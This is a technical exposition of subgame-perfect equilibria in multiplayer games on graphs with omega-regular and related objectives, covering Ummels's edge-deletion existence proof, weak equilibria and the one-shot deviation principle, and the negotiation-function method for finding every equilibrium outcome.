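In a finite game tree, backward induction produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The exit game has no last move from which to start, but it still has many subgame-perfect equilibria. Michael Ummels proved in 2005 that every game with omega-regular objectives on a finite arena has at least one such equilibrium, and his result covers a much larger class of objectives. *Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels 2010) gives the version of the proof that Ummels and Erich Grädel published in 2008.

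As with Nash equilibria, we need only consider parity objectives, because taking the product of the arena with the players' automata turns other omega-regular objectives into parity objectives.

The idea is to delete, round after round, the edges that a winning player would not take. Each round has two steps.

1. For every player *i*, solve the coalition game against player *i* on the edges that remain. The solution consists of player *i*'s winning region, a memoryless strategy with which player *i* wins from every vertex in the region, and a memoryless strategy with which the others win from every vertex outside it.
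2. At each vertex in this region that player *i* owns, keep the edge that player *i*'s winning strategy takes and delete the others.

The rounds continue until one deletes nothing, which must happen because the arena is finite. No vertex loses all its edges, since each vertex has only one owner.

In the first round of the threat game, player 1's winning region is {*x*} and player 2's is {*a*, *b*, *s*, *x*}. Player 2 owns *b* and wins by moving to *x*, so this round deletes the edge from *b* to *y*. In the second round, player 1 can also win from *a*, because *b* now leads only to *x*. This round therefore deletes the edge from *a* to *s*, which the first round kept, and the only play left from *a* is the one that ends in *x*. In the game where *n* players pass the token down to 0, each round deletes one more loop, starting at vertex 1 and moving up, so it takes *n* rounds to delete them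 all. In the exit game, the first round deletes nothing, because neither player can force a win from *p* or *q*.

After each round of deletions, player *i* wins every remaining play that starts in player *i*'s winning region. The winning strategy never lets the token leave the region, and the only edges left at player *i*'s vertices there are the ones this strategy takes. Later rounds only remove plays, so a vertex that enters player *i*'s winning region stays in it.

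The equilibrium strategies use only edges that remain at the end. The players agree on one remaining edge at each vertex and follow these edges until someone deviates. The others then punish that player with the strategy that wins the coalition game in the final arena. If one of the punishers deviates from the punishment, the rest punish this player instead. In the construction for Nash equilibria they could ignore a second deviation, but here the strategies must also form an equilibrium after histories in which several players have deviated.

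To check that no player gains by deviating, take any history and suppose that player *i* loses on the play that the strategies produce from there. This play uses only remaining edges, so it never visits player *i*'s winning region in the final arena, since player *i* would then win. Now suppose that player *i* leaves the play at some vertex *u*.

The procedure deletes edges of player *i* only inside player *i*'s winning region, so it has deleted none at *u*. Player *i* therefore moves along a remaining edge, and the others start or continue a punishment that wins from *u* in the final arena. The punishment also keeps the token out of player *i*'s winning region, so player *i* cannot use a deleted edge later. Player *i* still loses after the change.

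The proof also shows why these punishments are credible. If a punisher can force a win in the final arena from the token's current position, that player wins every remaining play from there. The player therefore still wins while punishing someone else along the remaining edges.

Every round except the last deletes at least one edge, so the number of rounds is at most the number of edges plus one. Each round solves one zero-sum parity game per player. Ummels shows that computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a parity game with many players is as hard as solving a zero-sum parity game, up to a polynomial factor. Together with the polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games that Kalai reports, this gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

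The procedure finds one subgame-perfect equilibrium but can miss others. Suppose player 1 wins by moving to either of two vertices, and player 2 wins at only one of them. Either move can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but the procedure keeps only one edge, and that choice determines whether player 2 wins. Finding all the equilibrium outcomes requires another method, which computes the least payoff that the owner of each vertex would accept.

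### Why determinacy alone does not suffice

For Nash equilibria, it was enough that the coalition games on the original arena are determined. Subgame perfection raises two further difficulties.

Determinacy does not establish that the punishers would want to punish. In the threat game the coalition can beat player 1 from *a*, but only by using the edge from *b* to *y*. To exclude such punishments, the existence proof has to apply determinacy again to the smaller games left after each round of deletions. Grädel states that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists if all the games that one can obtain from the coalition games by starting after a history and deleting vertices or edges are determined. For a Nash equilibrium, it is enough that the games obtained without deletions are determined.

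Deleting edges can make a determined game undetermined. Take a game in which the players alternate moves and neither side has a winning strategy, and add an edge from each of player 1's vertices to a certain win for player 1. Player 1 can now force a win from everywhere, so the new game is determined, but deleting the added edges restores the original undetermined game. This cannot happen with parity objectives, because a parity game with fewer edges is still a parity game and so is still determined. The same holds for all Borel objectives, and Ummels's theorem covers those too, even on infinite arenas.

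The other difficulty arises even with two players whose aims are opposed. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is then a pair of strategies such that, after every history, one of the two wins whatever the opponent does. Determinacy guarantees one side a winning strategy after each history, but not a single strategy that works after all of them. Suppose that player 1 owns a vertex *v* and can either stay there or move to a goal. After every history ending at *v*, staying once more and then moving to the goal is a winning strategy. But a player who restarts this strategy after each move stays at *v* forever and loses.

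For parity games, memoryless winning strategies solve this problem, because the same strategy wins from every vertex of the winning region. For general objectives, Grädel lets the player continue the strategy that began earliest among those that still win. Each switch is to a strategy that began earlier, so the player switches only finitely often and eventually follows a single winning strategy.

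Both proofs also depend on each player either winning or losing. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-player game with three ranked outcomes that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### Rational play after an irrational move

Subgame perfection requires the players to do as well as they can after every history, including histories that only a foolish move could produce. Critics object that this ignores what a foolish move reveals about the player who made it.

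Suppose that player 1 can end a game at once with payoffs (3, 0) or pass the token to player 2. Player 2 can then end the game with (0, 1) or pass the token back to player 1, who chooses between (2, 2) and (1, 0). By backward induction, player 1 would choose (2, 2) at the end, so player 2 should pass, and player 1 should therefore end the game at once for a payoff of 3. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 2 plans to pass if player 1 passes the token.

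But player 2 gets to move only if player 1 has given up 3 for at most 2. To continue, player 2 would have to trust this same player to prefer 2 to 1 at the next move. Ending the game and taking 1 for certain looks at least as sensible.

Defenders can reply that player 2 has to do something once the token has arrived, however it got there. Grädel similarly notes that each stretch of play puts the players in a different position, where they can revise their plans. According to *Multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (2014), subgame-perfect equilibria are also the more convincing solution from the standpoint of rationality. This justifies expecting player 2 to act in player 2's own interest, which the critics accept, but they doubt the prediction of player 1's next move.

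A better reply treats the foolish move as a slip. In 1975 Selten proposed a stricter concept, perfect equilibrium, in which players make each possible slip with a small probability, and these probabilities then shrink to zero. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) extends the idea to games with infinitely many strategies. If slips at different moves are independent, a slip at the first move gives player 2 no information about the last one, so player 2 is right to pass.

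How convincing this is depends on what causes the mistakes. A lost message may well be an isolated accident, but a faulty program tends to repeat its fault. In the example, if player 1 chooses wrongly at the end with probability ε, passing gives player 2 an average of 2(1 − ε), which is less than 1 only if ε is more than one half. So the equilibrium move, passing, is wrong only if player 2 thinks another mistake is more likely than not.

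No example quite like this one exists with win-or-lose payoffs. As long as a play on which a player wins is still possible, that player can hope that the others will go along with it. A move is therefore a mistake, whatever the player expects of the others, only if it gives up a win that the player could have forced and makes a loss certain. Because the loss is certain, all the player's later moves are equally good. Subgame perfection then puts no further constraint on this player, so nobody has to rely on the player to act rationally.

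A milder form of the objection remains. A player may turn down a certain win in the hope that someone else will blunder, and the others may then wonder what else this player will misjudge. Even this doubt does not arise in the threat game, because nobody has a choice after player 2's move at *b*. Player 2 can therefore compare *x* and *y* without any opinion about player 1.

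## Why checking one deviation at a time is not enough

Comparing two moves at *b* was enough to show that player 2's threat in the threat game is not credible. But the definition of subgame-perfect equilibrium also covers deviations that change a strategy at infinitely many histories.

If every play ends after a bounded number of moves, a strategy profile is subgame-perfect exactly when, after every history, the player to move cannot gain by changing only that move and then returning to the original strategy. Game theorists call this the one-shot deviation principle, and it is part of Harold Kuhn's 1953 proof that finite games with perfect information have subgame-perfect equilibria. The principle can fail for infinite plays, even with a single player.

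### A plan that no finite change improves

A player owns two vertices, *c* and *d*. From *c* the player either keeps the token there or moves it to *d*, and from *d* the token always returns to *c*. The player wins if the token visits *d* infinitely often, which is a Büchi objective.

Suppose the player plans to stay at *c* after every history. If the player changes this plan at one history, the token visits *d* once, returns to *c* and stays there. If the player changes it at finitely many histories, the token visits *d* only finitely many times. The player loses in both cases, but would win by moving to *d* every time. The plan therefore passes the one-shot check after every history, but it is not a Nash equilibrium and so not subgame-perfect.

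Switching from "always stay" to "always move" replaces only one edge, but it changes the strategy at every history that ends at *c*, and there are infinitely many of these. Checking a memoryless strategy one edge at a time is not enough either. Suppose a middle vertex lies between *c* and *d*, and from it the player can move to *d* or back to *c*. The player plans to stay at *c* and to turn back at the middle vertex. If only the choice at *c* changes, the token goes back and forth between *c* and the middle vertex. If only the choice at the middle vertex changes, the token visits *d* at most once before it settles at *c*. The player wins only by changing both choices.

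A correct check must allow a player to deviate infinitely often. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) gives such a check for strategy profiles that a finite machine can carry out. It constructs a new game in which each play traces two plays of the original game side by side. In the first, everybody follows the machine, and in the second, a single player may deviate any number of times. The profile fails if that player can do better in the second play than in the first. In the example, the first play stays at *c* while the second alternates between *c* and *d*. Because the new game has finitely many vertices, an algorithm can find this pattern as a loop.

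### Weak and very weak equilibria

*Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2015) defines two solution concepts based on these limited checks. A strategy profile is a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, no player gains by changing their strategy at finitely many histories. It is a very weak subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, no player gains by changing only the next move. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is weak, and every weak one is very weak. The plan to stay at *c* forever is weak, and therefore also very weak.

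Weak and very weak equilibria coincide. Suppose that a very weak equilibrium were not weak. Then after some history a player could gain by deviating finitely many times. Among all such deviations after that history, take one that departs from the original strategy as few times as possible along the play it produces.

After the deviation's last departure, the player follows the original strategy again, so only the first move differs in the subgame that starts at that departure. In a very weak equilibrium, such a change gains nothing, so the player does at least as well without the last departure. If it was the only departure, the deviation was not profitable. If there were others, they form a profitable deviation with fewer departures. Both cases contradict the choice of a profitable deviation with the fewest departures.

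This proof uses no property of the payoffs or the arena. It also proves the one-shot deviation principle for games that always end after a bounded number of moves, because every deviation in such games is finite. But it requires checking after every history. Suppose that a player needs two correct moves in a row to win, and plans to make the wrong move both times. At the start, changing only the first move gains nothing. A single change helps only after a history in which the player has made the first move correctly, because changing the second move then wins.

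A strategy profile can be a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium without being a Nash equilibrium, and vice versa. The plan to stay at *c* is a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. In the threat game, the Nash equilibrium that ends in *s* is not a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, because player 2 would gain by changing one move at *b*.

Other players can benefit from the difference between the concepts. In a Büchi game from a 2018 paper by Brihaye and colleagues, player 1 can win by going round a loop forever, or leave it for a vertex where player 2 wins. Suppose player 1 plans to leave at the first opportunity. Going round a few more times before leaving would not help player 1, so after any history that leads into the loop, the plan passes the weak test and player 2 wins. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 would go round forever and win.

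### Payoffs that a long beginning nearly fixes

A payoff function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a play nearly fixes the payoff. More precisely, for every play and every positive margin, there is a number *n* such that all plays that share its first *n* moves have payoffs within that margin of each other.

Discounted sums are continuous. Suppose each move earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The rewards after the first *n* moves together add at most 10 · 0.9ⁿ to the payoff, which is less than 0.0003 when *n* = 100.

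The one-shot deviation principle holds again when payoffs are continuous. Suppose that a player gains an amount *g* after some history by deviating infinitely often. The player can follow this deviation until every continuation gives a payoff within *g*/2 of the deviation's payoff, then return to the original strategy. The player then deviates only finitely often and still gains at least *g*/2. So if no player can gain by deviating finitely often, none can gain by deviating infinitely often, and every weak subgame-perfect equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

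The argument needs payoffs to be only lower semicontinuous, not continuous. Stopping a deviation late enough may raise the player's payoff a lot, but it must not lower it by more than a small amount. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2017), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, prove a one-shot deviation principle for a very general class of games with preferences of this kind. The better-known condition, "continuity at infinity", is stronger than necessary, as *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) points out.

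With win-or-lose payoffs, the half condition means that every win becomes certain after finitely many moves. Reachability objectives meet this condition. A player who wins by deviating can stop deviating once the token has visited the goal, so a finite deviation also wins. In 2018 Brihaye and colleagues used this argument to prove that weak and ordinary subgame-perfect equilibria coincide for reachability objectives.

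Safety objectives do not meet the condition, because a player who has avoided the forbidden set can still enter it later. Suppose a player at *c* can either stay there or move to a forbidden vertex *f*, and plans to move to *f* at once. Staying any finite number of times before moving to *f* still loses, but staying forever wins. The plan is therefore a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. The 2018 paper treats the two concepts as equivalent in one safety game, but in that game the players run out of choices after finitely many moves.

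Adding a cost for time makes reachability continuous in both directions. Suppose a player's cost is the number of moves until the token reaches the goal, or infinity if it never does. Brihaye and colleagues rescale a cost of *n* to 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) and an infinite cost to 1, which preserves the player's preferences between plays. Reaching the goal after 1,000 moves then has a cost of about 0.999, almost the same as never reaching it, so a long beginning without a visit to the goal nearly determines the cost.

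Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives, by contrast, do not satisfy the principle in general. The example with *c* and *d* is a counterexample for Büchi objectives and hence for parity objectives. The example with *f* is also a counterexample for co-Büchi objectives if the token stays at *f* once it gets there. The principle also fails for mean payoffs, which are long-run averages of rewards. If each move into *d* earns 1 and every other move earns 0, the average is 0 when the token stays at *c* or visits *d* only finitely many times, but ½ when it alternates between *c* and *d* forever.

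Even when the objective is badly behaved, the structure of the arena can make the one-shot check reliable. In the threat game each player makes only one choice, so all deviations are finite and the check is reliable. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger derive the principle for every game in which each player moves only finitely often.

### Weak equilibria where no subgame-perfect one exists

Every game on a finite arena with omega-regular objectives has a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, because Ummels's theorem provides a subgame-perfect one. With more than two possible payoffs, a game can have a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium but no subgame-perfect one. An example is the exit game with the following payoffs.

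| Where the play ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *e1*, because player 1 exits | 1 | 0 |
| *e2*, because player 2 exits | 2 | 1 |
| nowhere, because nobody exits | 0 | 2 |

Player 2 now likes the standoff best, and player 1 likes it least. This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, a result that Brihaye and colleagues credit to Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille.

Suppose there were such an equilibrium. Along the play where both players wait forever, player 1 must plan to exit at infinitely many points. Otherwise, from some point on, player 2 could get 2 by waiting forever, and so would have to get 2 in the equilibrium from there. That requires a standoff, in which player 1 gets 0 and would gain by exiting.

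Now take any of player 1's planned exits except the first. At the move just before it, player 2 exits, because exiting gives player 2 1 and waiting gives 0. One move earlier, player 1 waits, because waiting gives player 1 2 and exiting gives 1. At every earlier move, player 2 still gets 1 by exiting now or later, and player 1 still does better to wait for player 2's exit. So player 1 has no planned exit before the one we took, which contradicts our choice of an exit other than the first.

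But if player 1 always waits and player 2 always exits, the profile is a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 1 gets 2, the highest payoff. Player 2 gets 1 and can get more only by waiting forever. The outcomes of weak subgame-perfect equilibria in this game are exactly the plays on which player 2 eventually exits.

In *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria*, Bruyère, Le Roux and colleagues (2016) prove that a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many possible payoff vectors, even on an infinite graph. They also prove that one exists in every game on a finite arena with prefix-independent payoffs, such as mean payoffs.

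The second result is easiest to see if the token can get from every vertex to every other. The players agree on any play, and after a deviation they bring the token back to the start of that play and begin again. A single deviation then only causes a delay, which does not affect prefix-independent payoffs. Every payoff vector that some play achieves is therefore the payoff vector of a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the example with *c* and *d*, the player loses in one such equilibrium.

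Every finite arena contains at least one region that the token cannot leave and in which it can get from every vertex to every other. The proof fixes one payoff vector for each such region and lists, for every other vertex, the vectors that the token can still reach from there. It then deletes a vector from a vertex's list if the owner could move to a neighbour whose remaining vectors are all better for the owner, or if no route to the vector remains. The hard part is to show that no list ever becomes empty. In the exit game above, the vector of *e1* disappears at *q*, because player 2 prefers to move to *e2*. It then disappears at *p*, because waiting now leads only to *e2*.

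With infinitely many players, even a weak equilibrium may not exist. Suppose that players 1, 2, 3, … take turns, and each either stops the game or passes. If a player stops, that player and all later ones get 1, and all earlier ones get 2. If nobody ever stops, everyone gets 0. In a weak equilibrium, the remaining players could never all plan to pass, because the next player would gain by stopping. So some later player would always plan to stop. But then any player who plans to stop would gain by passing, because a later player will stop.

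### What weak equilibria are good for

Where weak and ordinary subgame-perfect equilibria coincide, a proof or an algorithm can work with the weak ones and compare only single moves. Brihaye and colleagues used this to construct finite-memory equilibria for players who want to reach their goals quickly. For parity objectives, the method keeps too many outcomes. In the example with *c* and *d*, the list at *c* keeps both winning and losing, because the player can always postpone moving to *d* and no single move guarantees a win. An exact method has to account for players who deviate infinitely often. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) treats plays with such deviations by one player as a separate case in a proof.

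Bruyère and colleagues also suggest that weak equilibria can describe real systems in their own right. Suppose a supervisor punishes each deviation with a small fixed probability, say 1%. A player then has about a 37% chance of escaping punishment over 100 deviations and less than a 1% chance over 500. A player who deviates forever will be punished with probability 1. The BitTorrent file-sharing protocol similarly denies bandwidth for a time to users who deviate.

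This justification assumes that somebody enforces the original strategy. That fits a user of a shared protocol, but not the player who plans to stay at *c*. Nobody else cares about that plan or would punish the player for dropping it, so the player can switch to the winning plan.

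## Requirements and negotiation: finding every subgame-perfect outcome

The deletion procedure from the existence proof can miss outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria (SPEs), because it discards edges that players could use in an equilibrium. An exact method keeps all the edges and records, for each vertex, whether its owner would accept losing from there. *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2021) develops this method for players who care about long-run averages. *On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2021) then adapts it to parity objectives. For other omega-regular objectives, one first takes the product of the arena with the players' parity automata.

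### Requirements

A requirement λ assigns to each vertex the least payoff that its owner will accept from there on. With win-or-lose payoffs, λ(*v*) = 1 means that the owner of *v* insists on winning, and λ(*v*) = 0 that the owner will accept a loss. A play is consistent with λ if, at every vertex it visits, the rest of the play gives the owner at least the required payoff. If the objectives are prefix-independent, a play is consistent with λ exactly when every player who owns a vertex with requirement 1 on the play wins the play.

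The Nash equilibrium outcomes are exactly the plays consistent with the requirement that assigns 1 to each vertex from which the owner can force a win against all the others, and 0 to every other vertex.

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the punishers also have requirements to meet. Suppose all players except player *i* form a coalition and fix their strategies. These strategies are rational with respect to λ if, after every history that can arise while the coalition follows them, player *i* can still continue so that the resulting play is consistent with λ. In the threat game, suppose λ(*b*) = 1 and player 2 plans to move from *b* to *y*. Once the token is at *b*, player 2 loses whatever player 1 does, so the plan is not rational with respect to λ.

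### The negotiation function

The negotiation function turns a requirement λ into a new one, nego(λ). At a vertex *v* that player *i* owns, the new value is the payoff that player *i* can secure from *v* if the others must use rational strategies:

nego(λ)(*v*) = the minimum, over all coalition strategies that are rational with respect to λ, of the highest payoff player *i* can get against them from *v*.

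The new value is 0 if some rational coalition strategies make player *i* lose whatever player *i* does, and 1 if player *i* has a winning reply to each of them. If the coalition has no rational strategies, the value is +∞.

The function never lowers a requirement. If λ(*v*) = 1 and the coalition's strategies are rational, player *i* can continue from *v* so that the play is consistent with λ, and player *i* wins every such play. The function is also monotone. Raising a requirement never lowers the result, because it leaves the coalition fewer rational strategies.

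We can therefore start with 0 at every vertex and apply the function repeatedly until nothing changes. The result, which we write λ*, is a fixed point, a requirement that the function leaves unchanged. It is the least fixed point because monotonicity keeps every requirement along the way at or below every fixed point. In a parity game with *n* vertices, at most *n* rounds change anything, because each of them raises at least one vertex from 0 to 1.

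Brice and colleagues proved that the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria are exactly the plays consistent with λ*. The Nash outcomes are the plays consistent with the requirement obtained after the first round.

### The threat game again

The table shows the iteration on the threat game. Player 1 owns *a*, and player 2 owns the other vertices.

| Requirement | *a* | *b* | *s* | *x* | *y* | Consistent plays from *a* |
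|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three |
| After round 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | those that end in *s* or *x* |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | the one that ends in *x* |

In round 1 every coalition strategy is rational, so the new value is 1 exactly at the vertices whose owner can force a win, and the two Nash outcomes remain.

In round 2 player 2 must win from *b*, so the only rational plan there is to move to *x*. Against this plan player 1 wins by moving to *b*, so the requirement at *a* rises to 1. A third round changes nothing. The play that ends in *s* is now ruled out because player 1 expects a better outcome.

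If the payoffs at *x* are (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), the threat to move to *y* is credible, so the requirements at *a* and *b* stay 0 and all three plays are subgame-perfect outcomes. In the exit game, the requirements at *p* and *q* also stay 0, so every play is a subgame-perfect outcome, as we found before.

### Why the theorem holds

Suppose first that a play π is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For each vertex *v* that the token can reach, let λ(*v*) be 1 if, after every history that ends at *v*, the owner of *v* wins when everyone follows the equilibrium from then on, and 0 otherwise. Every play that the equilibrium produces, after any history, is then consistent with the requirement λ.

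This λ is a fixed point. Let player *i* own a vertex *v* with λ(*v*) = 0. After some history *h* that ends at *v*, player *i* loses in the equilibrium. The others' strategies after *h* are rational with respect to λ, because player *i* can always continue with the equilibrium strategy. Player *i* has no winning reply, since otherwise player *i* would gain by deviating after *h*. So nego(λ)(*v*) = 0. At the vertices with requirement 1, the value cannot rise to +∞, because the others' equilibrium strategies are rational there too. Since λ* is the least fixed point, π is also consistent with λ*.

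This half of the proof uses prefix-independence to move the coalition's strategies. These strategies beat player *i* after the history *h*, whereas the negotiation function concerns plays that start at *v*. When objectives are prefix-independent, a play from *v* has the same winners whether or not *h* comes before it.

For the other half, take a play π that is consistent with λ*. The players follow π until someone leaves it. Whenever a player *i* leaves the planned play at a vertex *u*, the others respond as follows.

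- If λ*(*u*) = 0, they switch to rational strategies that make player *i* lose whatever player *i* does. Such strategies exist because nego(λ*)(*u*) is also 0.
- If λ*(*u*) = 1, they switch to any rational strategies against player *i*.
- If they are already carrying out a punishment that player *i* cannot escape, they continue it.

In each case, player *i* plans to continue so that the play is consistent with λ*. If a punisher deviates from the planned play, the others apply the same rules to that punisher.

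After every history, the planned play is then consistent with λ*. Suppose that player *i* loses on this play and deviates from it at a vertex *u*. Since player *i* owns *u*, consistency implies that λ*(*u*) = 0. The other players are therefore either already carrying out a punishment that player *i* cannot escape, or they start one at *u*. Player *i* loses either way, so deviating doesn't help. Because the objectives are prefix-independent, a punishment that works from *u* works whatever happened earlier.

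With more than two payoffs, Brice's general proof needs more care. A player who deviates several times may move to vertices where the others could hold that player to a lower payoff than before. The others then have to restart the punishment, or the later deviations might benefit the deviating player.

### When no consistent play exists

A value of +∞ means that no plan can satisfy everyone's requirements. In a parity game, λ* never takes this value. Brice and colleagues show that the deletion procedure also leads to a fixed point whose values are all 0 or 1, and λ*, as the least fixed point, cannot be higher. This gives a second proof of Ummels's existence theorem.

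With more payoffs it can happen, and the iteration then proves that there is no subgame-perfect equilibrium. It happens in the version of the exit game that we already know has none, where the payoffs are (1, 0) if player 1 exits, (2, 1) if player 2 exits and (0, 2) if nobody does.

| After round | Player 1 requires at *p* | Player 2 requires at *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
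| 4 | +∞ | +∞ |

In round 1, each player can secure 1 by exiting. In round 2, player 2 needs at least 1 and so cannot plan to let player 1 exit. Player 2 also cannot plan a standoff, since player 1 would get less than 1. Player 2 must therefore plan to exit eventually, so player 1 can secure 2 by waiting. In round 3, player 1 will no longer exit for a payoff of 1, so player 2 can secure 2 by waiting forever, but no play gives both players 2.

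### Proposals and deviations

The definition of the negotiation function refers to infinitely many strategies, so it does not directly give a way to compute the function. Brice and colleagues compute it with the abstract negotiation game, a two-player zero-sum game that János Flesch and Arkadi Predtetchinski introduced in 2017 for another purpose. The game tests whether the coalition has a rational way to beat player *i* from a vertex *v*. Prover acts for the coalition and Challenger for player *i*.

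1. Prover proposes a play that starts at the current vertex and is consistent with λ.
2. Challenger either accepts it or follows it as far as some vertex of player *i*, and there takes a different edge.
3. After a deviation, Prover proposes a new consistent play from the vertex that the token has reached, and so on.

If Challenger accepts a play, the result is the path travelled so far followed by that play. If Challenger deviates forever, the result is the infinite path formed by the travelled pieces. Challenger wins if player *i* wins on the result. If there is a λ-consistent play from every vertex, nego(λ)(*v*) = 0 exactly when Prover has a winning strategy.

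In round 1 of the threat game, Prover can propose the play from *a* that ends in *s*. If Challenger moves to *b* instead, Prover proposes to continue to *y*, and Challenger has no further chance to deviate. In round 2, Prover may no longer propose *y*, because player 2 requires a win at *b*, so Prover has to propose *x*. Challenger accepts and wins.

Challenger may need to deviate infinitely often. In a variant of the earlier example with *c* and *d*, player 2 owns *d* and can either return the token to *c* or move it to a new vertex *t*, where it stays forever. Player 1 still owns *c* and wins if the token visits *d* infinitely often, while player 2 wins if it visits *c* infinitely often.

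After round 1 the requirement is 1 at *d*, because player 2 can always return the token to *c*. It is 0 at *c*, because player 2 could move to *t*. Staying at *c* forever is therefore a Nash outcome, sustained by player 2's threat to move to *t*.

In round 2, suppose that Prover proposes to stay at *c* forever. Challenger moves to *d*. Prover may not propose *t*, where player 2 loses, so Prover proposes to return to *c* and stay there. Player 1 loses on all these plays, so Challenger would lose by accepting one. If Challenger moves to *d* every time, the token visits *d* infinitely often and Challenger wins. If Prover proposes a play that keeps visiting *d*, Challenger wins by accepting it. The requirement at *c* therefore rises to 1, and the subgame-perfect outcomes from *c* are exactly the plays on which both players win.

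*The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) gives the corresponding method for weak subgame-perfect equilibria, which can be checked by testing only single deviations. For each edge from a vertex, the function takes the owner's payoff in the worst consistent play that could follow. The new requirement at the vertex is the highest of these payoffs. In the game with *c*, *d* and *t*, the requirement stays at 0 at every vertex, so every play is the outcome of a weak equilibrium, including the one that goes straight to *t*, where both players lose.

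### A finite check

Brice and colleagues show that Prover needs only finitely many of the infinitely many possible plays. The only relevant features of a proposal are which vertices recur forever and, at each point, which vertex the token is on and which ones it has already visited. In an arena with *n* vertices, Prover can therefore replace every play with a lasso whose path has at most *n*³ + *n*² vertices and whose loop has at most *n*². Prover can also propose the same lasso each time it starts from a given vertex, so its strategy can be written as a list of *n* lassos.

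To check such a list, the method draws a deviation graph. Its nodes are the proposed lassos. An edge leads from one lasso to another if Challenger can leave the first and arrive at the vertex where the second begins. The edge gets the largest of player *i*'s colours that the token meets on the first lasso up to the point where Challenger leaves. Challenger can beat the list in only two ways:

- by reaching a lasso on which player *i* wins, and accepting it
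- by following an infinite path of deviations on which the largest recurring colour is even

A computer can test for both quickly.

The following Büchi game is a variant of an example by Brice and colleagues. Player 1 wins if the token visits *z* infinitely often, player 2 if it visits *z* or *r* infinitely often, and player 3 if it visits *z* or *m* infinitely often.

| Vertex | Owner | Edges to | Requirement after round 1 |
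|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | player 2 | *z*, *k* | 1 |
| *k* | player 3 | *m*, *r* | 1 |
| *m* | player 1 | *k*, *u* | 0 |
| *r* | player 3 | *k* | 1 |
| *z* | player 1 | *z* | 1 |

Player 2 can force a win from *u* by moving to *z*. Player 3 can force a win from *k* by always moving to *m*. This works because player 1 must then move the token back to *k* or to *u*, and from *u* it goes to *z* or back to *k*. Player 1 cannot force a win from *m*, because only player 2 can bring the token to *z*.

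The requirement at *m* stays 0 in round 2, and the iteration ends, because Prover can keep Challenger from reaching *z*. Prover always proposes that the token alternate between *m* and *r*, passing through *k* each time. From *u*, Prover proposes moving to *k* and then alternating in the same way. Players 2 and 3 win all these plays, so the plays are consistent. Challenger can deviate only at *m*, by moving to *u*, and Prover then makes the proposal for *u*. In the deviation graph, every edge that Challenger can use leads to this proposal and has colour 1.

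The subgame-perfect outcomes from *u* are therefore exactly the plays on which players 2 and 3 win. One of them is the play that goes to *k* and alternates between *m* and *r* forever, and player 1 loses on it. The deletion procedure misses this play. It deletes the edges from *u* to *k* and from *k* to *r* because the forced wins of players 2 and 3 do not use them. Player 1 can then force a win from *m*, and the only play left from *u* goes to *z*. The requirement that is 1 everywhere is also a fixed point, but not the least one.

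The example also shows how little rationality requires of the punishers when a player deviates forever. If player 1 always moves from *m* to *u* and players 2 and 3 follow Prover's proposals, the token repeats *u*, *k*, *m* and never visits *r*. Player 2 loses, although player 2 could win at once by moving from *u* to *z*. Player 2's plan is still rational, because at every moment player 2 would win if player 1 stopped deviating. As Brice puts it, the punishers assume that the deviating player will eventually follow the plan.

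Player 2 might not keep this assumption after a thousand deviations. Here player 3 could remove the problem by moving to *r* after every visit to *m*, but neither rationality nor subgame perfection requires it. This objection applies to subgame-perfect equilibrium itself, which tests a player's strategy only against the others' planned behaviour, however often the others have departed from their plans.

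### The complete algorithm

To decide whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium has a given payoff vector, an algorithm can guess a requirement, a list of lassos for each vertex with requirement 0, and an outcome with that payoff vector. It then checks that the requirement is a fixed point and that the outcome is consistent with it. The requirement need not be the least fixed point λ*, because a play consistent with any fixed point is also consistent with λ*. The guesses have polynomial size and can be checked in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

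An algorithm can also compute λ* without guessing, using a finite version of the game between Prover and Challenger in which Prover proposes one edge at a time. The game keeps a list of the players who have required a win since Challenger last deviated. Prover wins if player *i* loses and, if the deviations stop, every player on the list wins. This zero-sum game combines several parity conditions and may need a copy of the arena for every possible list, so up to 2ᵖ copies for *p* players.

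Each round of the iteration solves this game from every vertex, and at most *n* rounds change the requirement. The last step is the path search used for Nash equilibria, except that instead of removing the losing players' winning regions, it removes the vertices where those players require a win.

### Other routes to the same outcomes

Before negotiation, the standard method for parity games was the one Grädel and Ummels published in 2008, which uses alternating tree automata. It represents a strategy profile as an infinite tree of all histories, with a mark on the edge that the player to move would choose after each history. An alternating automaton can split into copies that must all accept, and can also choose between alternatives. It can therefore check, for every history and every player, that the player either wins on the marked path from there or loses on every path from there on which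 the other players follow the marks.

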